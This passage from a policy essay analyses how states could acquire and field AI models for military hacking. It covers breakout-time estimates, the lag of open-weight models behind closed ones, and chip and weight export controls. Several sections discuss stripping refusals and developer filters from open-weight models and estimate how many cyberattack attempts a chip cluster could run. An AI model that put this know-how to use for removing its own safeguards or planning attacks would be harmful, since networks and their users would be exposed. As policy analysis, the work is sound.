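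Some of the claims are also hard to take at face value. The Xi'an researchers said their system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. That is about 17 seconds per scenario for the humans, too little for serious analysis, so the comparison is little evidence of the quality of the system's work. Norinco unveiled its vehicle only weeks after R1 came out, so it probably either added DeepSeek late to a mostly finished design or exaggerated the model's role in its publicity.

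The PLA has probably used American open-weight models too. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judges that the foreign models the PLA has adapted for intelligence work very likely include some from Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama family. It also describes a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence research institute proposed training a military model on intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources. Such training would add a capability using data that few organisations outside government have.

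Chinese military researchers have also trained their own models on the outputs of closed models. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, describes a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit that wanted help with sensitive source code. The researchers thought outside models were unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The finished model ran entirely inside military networks, where a unit with a good open-weight model could run it from the start.

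### What remains after refusals are gone

Under the four tests, removing refusals is not much like building a nuclear weapon. It is quick and cheap, and a state can do it on its own computers without anyone outside noticing. There are also civilian reasons to do it. OpenAI did it to measure the risks of its own model, and a company that tests its clients' networks would want a model that doesn't refuse to attack those networks. For hacking, the step may not exist, since K3's safeguards allowed such work from the start.

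Publishing the weights therefore removes the need for the developer's permission, and safety training does not restore it. A state still needs a model capable enough for the task, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the closed ones. It also needs the computers to run the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per weight, storing them would take the memory of about 20 H200 chips, which an army can fit in a server room but not in a small drone. The two models the PLA laboratory named in May 2025 are about 40 and 90 times smaller than K3.

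Running costs are modest by comparison. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model of June 2026, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

The system around the model is the larger expense. The PLA can download the model for free, and it rarely requests the model alone. It usually requests a training range, a command system or an image-comparison tool, with DeepSeek as one component. Jamestown Foundation found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build such tools. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose defence contracts are for AI hardware and appear to be worth tens of millions of renminbi.

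Chinese military experts have also raised doubts about DeepSeek, but none of the doubts Jamestown describes concerns refusals. Specialists at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy thought R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms. They considered another DeepSeek model better suited, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes reported that response times varied, that they could not reliably reproduce results on a strained network, and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. A model that picks the wrong targets endangers the army using it, and removing its refusals does not correct this. The PLA would have to find such errors through its own testing, as it would with any other weapon.

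## How should breakout time be counted for AI?

AI breakout time has to run from the decision to seek a military capability until that capability is usable. Iran's breakout time covers only the production of uranium. An equivalent measure for AI would cover only getting the model, which would take a few hours for any state satisfied with an open-weight one, and it would not show when an army would be ready. A PLA unit could download a DeepSeek model in an afternoon, but it would still need computers to run the model and a system to use it in.

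### What can happen at the same time

A state can train a model, buy access to one, download one or steal one. Training is the slowest route for a state starting from nothing, because the clusters that train frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The time needed to buy access depends on how quickly the developer agrees. Stealing a closed model would avoid the wait for an open-weight equivalent, but nobody can predict how long the break-in would take.

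Download time is easier to calculate. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take about six hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would take about 45 minutes.

Once a state has decided to acquire a model, it can immediately start reserving chips, setting up secure computers and training operators on an older open-weight model. But it can't alter or test the new model until it has it. Part of fielding can therefore overlap with acquisition, while the rest has to come afterward, much as final assembly of a bomb has to wait for the uranium.

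Let A be the time to acquire the model, T the time to alter it, P the time to prepare for fielding, C the time to secure inference compute, and V the time for final testing and approval. If the state does as much as possible in parallel:

Total = max(A + T, P, C) + V

If the state does everything in sequence, the total is the sum of all five times. For hacking, T is close to zero. If the state also has enough chips, the total when it works in parallel is max(A, P) + V, so only acquisition and fielding affect the total.

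### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

For a state that relies on downloads, A depends on which capability the state wants. It can download today's best open-weight model within a day. If it wants a capability that only closed models have today, it has to wait until an open-weight model catches up.

In the newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka looked up the date on which a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

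Most other estimates of the lag in general ability are somewhat longer. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to how well the model would handle unfamiliar military problems.

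In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in October.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
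| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The two hacking estimates differ partly because AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so by AISI's method it was only about four to six months behind. Some of the scores come from just a few tests.

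Estimates conflict on whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would soon catch up if both trends held. But in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the estimated average lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. All these estimates leave out unreleased models.

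### How many attacks a cluster can run

AISI's cyber ranges allow a rough estimate of how much inference compute a military would need. At advertised token prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones, one of these ranges, costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A full attempt uses 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed.

We can estimate the number of chips from these prices by assuming that an advanced chip rents for $3 an hour and that the advertised price just covers the rent. A $46 attempt with GLM-5.2 would then use about 15 chip-hours. If each attempt lasted about 15 hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, it would occupy one chip on average. At DeepSeek's much lower price, one chip would run about 39 attempts at once.

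| Chips | Attempts at once, GLM-5.2 | Attempts per day, GLM-5.2 | Attempts at once, DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | About 30 | About 800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | About 1,600 | About 39,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | About 16,000 | About 390,000 |

The DeepSeek column is probably too high for many clusters, since the company may sell below cost and large providers share each chip among many users. Still, the low prices are more plausible than they look, because rereading stored text takes far less computing than processing new text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that agents working on long programming tasks reread stored text for more than 95 percent of their tokens. An attack that constantly brought in new material would cost more. On the other hand, newer chips will run more attempts. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity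 to run agents grew almost twice as much in a year as its raw computing power.

AISI capped its shorter, narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each, a fortieth of the budget for a range, so 1,000 chips running GLM-5.2 could complete more than 60,000 of them a day.

A military would probably run out of targets before it ran out of chips. Kimi K3 succeeded in one in ten attempts on The Last Ones. At that rate, 1,600 attempts a day on real networks that were as weakly defended would produce about 160 successes. But each attempt needs a foothold in the network, and few states have footholds in 1,600 networks worth attacking. A state could repeat attempts on the same network, but defenders might notice.

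### Three illustrative cases

Suppose a usable capability means launching 1,000 attempts a day, each using 100 million tokens, at networks the state can already access. At the GLM-5.2 rate, that takes about 640 chips. Each state below has an established cyber force. All the times are assumptions except the download time.

| Stage | Own frontier developer | Open-weight model, domestic data centre | Open-weight model, rented compute |
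|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire the model (A) | 14 days to amend an existing contract | 1 day to download and check the files | 1 day, same |
| Alter it (T) | 7 days for the developer to remove filters | 7 days to remove any refusals | 7 days, same |
| Prepare for fielding (P) | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Secure compute (C) | None; the developer has the chips | 14 days to take over civilian chips | 60 days to rent chips through front companies |
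| Final testing and approval (V) | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total in parallel | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The 60 days for fielding are based on reports that the NSA was apparently exploring offensive uses of Mythos about two months after Anthropic announced it. The even split between preparation and testing is a guess.

Cutting alteration time to zero would not shorten the total in any of the three cases, because preparation or compute takes longer. In the second case, alteration could take up to 29 days without lengthening the total. For Iran, by contrast, weaponization takes most of the time.

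The first two states are ready on the same day, but the state with its own developer has the best model available to it, while the other's is probably several months behind at hacking. If the second state required a model as capable as today's closed ones, it might have to wait about 200 days for an open-weight equivalent, which would make up most of its new total of 237 days. That total is longer than the US estimate for Iran before the June 2025 strikes.

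Many states would be in the third position. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else.

The 60 days for renting is the weakest assumption in the table, because a state could instead pay a company that already runs the model it wants. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The state in this example would need 100 billion a day, or 0.25 percent of that, which would cost about $46,000 a day at GLM-5.2's price. It might get access within a day, which would cut its total breakout time to 60 days. But the host could see the requests and close the account, and few military commanders would send it details of their targets.

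A customer who rents bare chips can hide more from the supplier, but the chips may be hard to find. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A government with its own data centre can move civilian users off its chips, while a foreign customer has to outbid those users.

The assumptions about fielding affect the totals more than those about alteration. If a state without a cyber force needed a year to build one, all three totals would be 395 days. But if a state already used an older model in its operations, it would need little preparation and might test a replacement in a week. If compute were also in place, the first state would be ready in 28 days and either of the others in 15, because the states with downloads have no contract to amend.

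These totals leave out the time needed to get into a particular enemy network, which could exceed everything in the table. They also exclude the use of other weapons. A state that wanted the model to plan an air campaign would need the data links and target records that took the Pentagon years to assemble.

### The adaptation buffer

Breakout time starts when one government makes a decision, often in secret. Defenders against AI-assisted attacks can instead start counting when a frontier model first shows a new ability, since they can expect others to have it before long. Toner calls the time until the ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use to prepare.

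Toner's argument depends on how the cost of AI changes. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but matching a given level of ability gets cheaper. What once took a world-class cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, governments could control bomb-making by watching enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and governments would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

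For this reason, Toner thinks governments can't permanently keep a fixed level of hacking or biological ability away from terrorists, and that trying would require very invasive controls. Governments should use the buffer to make attacks less harmful. They could help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, build the latest defensive tools into common software, and plan for recovery after a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controls on how AI spreads become less practical as more developers can build it.

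Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer a little by delaying open releases, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks adds about 8 percent to a six-month buffer, which is little help to an organisation that takes months to replace old software.

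The size of the remaining buffer for hacking is disputed. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models had already caught up, but later scores don't support this for Mythos itself. In October, Mantell and Stewart put Mythos Preview at 165 on the cyber index, five points above GLM-5.3, so no open-weight model in their comparison had matched it six months after its announcement. By then, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171.

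But Uren is right that attackers don't need the best model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee 2026), researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Without human help, the model used the fixes to build working attacks on six unrepaired versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The same approach failed against Chrome. Epoch AI ran the experiments offline, so they don't show how many real users an attacker would reach.

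States can shorten the buffer in ways that the criminals and terrorists Toner wrote about usually can't. They can order a domestic developer to cooperate, steal weights or buy access through an ally. A state with its own frontier developer can use a new ability before the public knows it exists, so its rivals may have no buffer at all. The buffer is most useful for estimating when states that depend on open-weight models will catch up. In the second case above, such a state's enemies would have about 200 days before the equivalent model appeared, plus the 37 days the state would then need to alter and test it.

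Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, the buffer for the new ability would be almost zero, because people would already have the weights on their computers.

### Where the nuclear measure fails

Nuclear breakout time is the time a state needs to produce a fixed amount of material, enough for one bomb. AI capability has no equivalent quantity, so the cases above use an invented threshold of 1,000 attempts a day. A different threshold would change the results. If the threshold were 30 attempts a day, a state could use about 20 chips, which it might find in a university, and the third state would not need its 60 days of renting.

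Measuring only the model doesn't solve this, because the same model can do more with more compute. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens and expected it to improve further beyond that. AISI also reported that GPT-5.5 always solved five of its six longest narrow tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt without the cap. An observer who knows which model a state has would also need to know how much compute the state can use for each attack.

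Unlike uranium, AI capability also loses value when defenders respond. A bomb built from a 20-year-old stockpile would still destroy a city, but an exploit may stop working when its target installs an update. Defenders can use frontier models to find and fix bugs faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Any attacker who had been saving one of those bugs could no longer use it against users who had updated.

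Many organisations update slowly, so old capabilities don't become useless at once. A military's model might stop working against a bank but still work against a factory with neglected systems. In October, defenders rushed to repair systems after a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, and emergency responders were reportedly strained. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

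Rivals' progress reduces the value of a model too. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that the best models can handle grows by about a third in 60 days and roughly triples in 237. A state that waits for an open-weight equivalent of today's closed models would therefore get it when its strongest rivals were already far ahead. It could still use the model against weaker neighbours, so a useful estimate of breakout time would have to specify the target as well as the task.

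A model's capabilities can also improve without any event that outsiders could notice. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was not a new release, but it completed The Last Ones twice as often as the first. AISI concluded that big jumps don't always require a new release. A developer could give such a checkpoint to its government under the same name and contract, and it would run on the same chips.

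Enrichment can be secret too, but even a covert plant needs centrifuges and a supply of uranium. Watching large training runs might reveal that a developer is building a new model, but not that a military had raised its token budget from 2.5 million to 100 million or written better software to guide the model it already had.

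## Where can the spread of military AI capability still be blocked?

A government trying to stop a nuclear weapons programme can tolerate civilian reactors and look for later work on detonators and metal cores. An AI model that can hack may need no comparable work before military use, which would leave the government nothing to look for after the model's release. Policymakers who accept this tend to conclude that controls have to apply before release.

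Earlier controls affect more people who have no military purpose. Restricting fast detonators affects few businesses because they have few uses outside weapons, while restricting AI chips affects every hospital, bank and software company that wants to use them. The case for early control is also weaker for armed drones, because governments can still restrict the munitions, whichever small model steers the drone.

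A chokepoint is an input or stage that few actors control and that everyone seeking the capability needs. The five possible chokepoints for AI are chips, training runs, weights, access to models, and the research findings that models help produce.

### Chips

Officials can count chips and track their shipments, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of these chips, that TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that Nvidia dominates chip design. The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits chip production, so Li and Bye (2026) use memory shipments to forecast it in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*.

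The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation. US policy has changed direction several times since.

| Date | US action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on exports of advanced chips to China | Later rules tightened them |
| October 2023 | Executive order sets a reporting threshold for training runs | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
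| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework covers chips worldwide and some model weights | The government never enforced it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | Nvidia had stopped shipping by November |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | In force |

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in the last days of the Biden administration, was the broadest of these measures. Trusted allies got easier access to chips, countries of concern got almost none, and the rest got quotas measured in computing power. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it planned to withdraw the framework. Gupta and Reddie recount that it called the framework a burden on industry and harmful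 to diplomatic relations. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the framework was still legally in effect, so companies had to judge how risky it was to ignore it.

The administration then loosened the rules for China, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers there, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions. Exporters must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. An American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the rules on military users still apply.

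These conditions protect American supply better than they separate civilian from military use. The laboratory can confirm how fast a chip runs, but not whether it will later be used to write commercial software or attack a network.

Beijing did more than Washington to keep these Nvidia chips out of China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but that China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping them.

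The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that in 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that renting computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not legally import. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

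Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

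The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The bureau cited the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. In October, Elliot Stewart of Epoch AI reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The requirement also affects Malaysian and Brazilian companies that want the chips for ordinary business.

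### Training a model and running one

How much a chip limit hampers a military depends on whether it wants to train a frontier model or run one it has downloaded. The table below compares the two, assuming each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in training. The figures for attacks are based on a rough estimate of 15 chip-hours for each attempt by the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to attack AISI's simulated company network.

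| Advanced chips | Time to train a model with 10²⁶ operations | Attack attempts per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (a PLA laboratory's request in 2025) | About 500 years | About 25 |
| 760 (threshold in the November rule) | About 10 years | About 1,200 |
| 10,000 (one large Chinese internet company) | About 10 months | About 16,000 |
| 60,000 ($3 billion of smuggling, at $50,000 a chip) | About 7 weeks | About 94,000 |
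| 600,000 (the stock in Hong Kong) | About 5 days, if one cluster could link them all | About 940,000 |

A customer just under the November threshold would need a decade to train a model of this size, but could make more than 1,000 attack attempts a day with a downloaded one. Training is also hard to spread over distant sites because the chips must exchange data constantly, whereas attack attempts can run independently. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a customer could stay below it by renting from several unconnected companies.

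### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

Gupta and Reddie think US policy has wrongly focused on computing power. They use "LLM Mirage" for the belief that AI's national security risks grow in proportion to the computing power used to train large language models. They trace this belief to research showing that models improved predictably as developers increased computing power and data together. Computing power became a convenient measure of how advanced a model was. In 2020 the policy scholar Ben Buchanan argued that computing power also gave the United States lasting leverage, because few countries can make advanced chips. Officials then began to treat computing power, which limits frontier research, as a measure of danger.

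Developers can get around such a measure by using weaker chips more efficiently, as Chinese companies did when they trained Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with the export rules. Militaries can also get around it by building small, specialised models for drones and targeting, which need far less computing power than any threshold covers.

Gupta and Reddie also blame the measure for the policy's instability. The government had never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so it could withdraw the Diffusion Framework and approve the H200 without showing that the danger had fallen, and the argument moved to revenue and competitiveness. But the burden on civilian activity probably mattered at least as much. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry, and a better definition of weaponization would not have made the quotas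 less burdensome for them.

Under one proposal, export limits would depend on tests of what particular combinations of chips, data and algorithms can do. A government centre would run the tests continuously on secure computers. Chip makers would have to submit new hardware for testing before they could get export licences. If the tests showed that mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would immediately lower its thresholds.

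This would catch specialised systems that current thresholds miss. For hacking, however, it could extend controls to ordinary equipment. A Kimi K3-sized model fits in the memory of about 20 H200s, and the PLA laboratory's request shows that a single research unit might order that many. A threshold low enough to stop one copy from running would also cover universities and medium-sized companies around the world.

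The best reply to Gupta and Reddie is that a military may want to run many copies. A state with more chips can search more software for flaws, attack more networks and defend more of its own. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this constraint is real but loosening quickly:

- The world's chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, according to Sevilla. The range is wide because long requests take more work.
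- Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.
- Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power.
- Li and Bye estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

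If the world's AI chips could run 100 million agents, a state with a thousandth of those chips could run 100,000, far more than the roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. A small share of the world's chips would therefore be enough for a serious campaign, but not to match a rival with hundreds of times as many. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, which gives it an advantage in any contest where both sides use agents on a large scale.

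The United States keeps that advantage only if it continues to add chips, because any given task keeps getting cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a job that needs 640 chips today would need about 70 in a year, if the number of chips falls in line with cost. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead in scale than at keeping a state from gaining a particular ability.

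### Training runs

Monitoring training runs would give governments earlier notice of new models. The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of what the model could do. The stated reason for the threshold was the risk that models could help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or attack computer networks.

A fixed training-compute threshold soon covers ordinary products. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times the threshold. If that growth continues, a threshold that matches the largest runs in one year will be less than 1% of their size three years later. Regulators can raise the threshold, but by then better algorithms may let developers get dangerous abilities from smaller runs.

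In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a more ambitious scheme in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed size. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody could alter without detection. A joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the two didn't match.

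A large training run is fairly easy to detect before the model is finished, because it uses a great deal of power and many chips. Checking that it stayed within an agreed limit is harder. Inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the training job involves. They could also learn from the answers how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading developer trains its models.

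Summary reports would leak information too. A record of outages would help a rival judge how reliable the country's data centres are, and the rival could keep it to analyse years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants monitoring equipment that confirms compliance and reveals as little else as possible, with a way for the inspected country to check what left the site. It is still uncertain whether anyone can build such equipment to withstand a hostile state.

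Daley compares the problem to the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Something similar could happen with AI. Fear of spying could limit inspectors' access, which would leave doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents could use those doubts to demand stricter inspections than the other side would accept.

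Timing matters even more. Daley writes that a system that discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Under the table's assumptions, 100,000 chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so an inspector who received quarterly reports might learn of the run two months after it ended. Copying the weights takes hours. A state caught diverting uranium may still have months of metalwork ahead of it, whereas an established cyber force with a finished model might have only a few weeks of preparation left.

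Daley proposes monitoring training runs while they are under way, investigating suspicions quickly and agreeing on penalties beforehand. This could provide warning that a powerful model was coming, but it would reveal much less about military plans, because every large commercial model would require the same declaration.

Either government might refuse to join. Daley assumes that both value warning more than secrecy, which is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. A government that thought it could turn a short lead into permanent superiority would have good reason to hide its progress.

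### Weights and access

Controlling a trained model means controlling copies of its weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Diffusion Framework covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The framework did not apply this control to open-weight models. The November rule formally removed most of the framework, including its category for model weights.

A control on closed weights can stop a law-abiding developer from placing a model in a foreign data centre, but it can't stop theft. Extending the control to open-weight models would help only if other countries did the same. In early December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was well behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the US government had banned domestic open releases, foreign armies could still have downloaded the better Chinese model, while American researchers and companies would have lost access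 to the American models.

Protecting closed weights from theft burdens civilian users much less, because the developer pays for the security and customers can keep using the model. The benefit lasts only for the months before an open-weight model catches up, but during those months stolen weights would give a foreign military the best hacking model in the world without the developer's filters.

Developers and the U.S. government can also limit who uses a hosted model, although the government's June order led Anthropic to shut out American businesses too. The government's legal basis for doing this routinely is unclear. Wiley notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that foreigners don't receive an export when they use software on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code. The November rule narrows that position for rented chips but doesn't set up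 a general licensing system for people who send questions to a model.

### Research findings

Sometimes a model's discoveries are themselves sensitive. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and lets computers verify who sent a message. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

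The *New York Times* had reported a few days earlier that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. The NSA both intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, so it is unclear from the request whether the agency wanted to use the weaknesses, fix them or both.

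The restricted findings differ from those in four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. The papers contain results by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack doesn't break the current US standards but will probably improve. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the restricted findings concern cryptography already in use. These findings led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

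A finding of this kind can have intelligence value before anyone builds a tool from it. An agency that knows how to break a cipher may be able to read messages that a rival believes are safe, until the rival stops using that cipher. The method might also fit in a short document, and someone who obtained that document would not need the model, its weights or the computing power used to find the method. They might still need intercepted messages and a lot of computing power to carry out the attack, but the companies have not published enough to show how much.

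Secrecy can therefore protect a finding for a while, but it leaves banks and software makers unable to judge their exposure. Foreign cryptographers can also learn from the public warnings that there is something to find. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. Google DeepMind's work supports her argument. In November it announced that its agents, with help from human experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of the RSA cipher within weeks.

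### The case against non-proliferation

Horowitz and Kahn argue against looking for a nuclear-style chokepoint in AI. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel. It works because its members control uranium and plutonium, which other states can't easily replace. They see no such input for AI. Smugglers already move chips, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and developers have commercial reasons to spread their models widely.

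They also argue that restricting AI as tightly as nuclear technology would do far more economic damage, because AI has uses in almost every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. They think export controls can give governments time, but governments still have to decide how to use it.

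One proposal is to adapt existing regulators of particular activities rather than create an "IAEA for AI". Its models include the American regulator of food and medicines and the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications. Bank regulators would oversee AI in lending, and defence ministries would test AI in weapons. Shared standards would give governments and customers reason to trust what others deploy.

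The argument about chips has held up only partly since June 2025. Most of the world's AI computing power still goes to the United States, and China has received only about a tenth, even counting reported smuggling. But Chinese developers have kept releasing open-weight models that are months behind the best closed ones, as one would expect from Horowitz and Kahn's argument. Horowitz and Kahn also foresaw that states with good enough open models would have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. That is true of a state that wants to run 1,000 attacks a day, but less so of one that wants to outmatch the United States.

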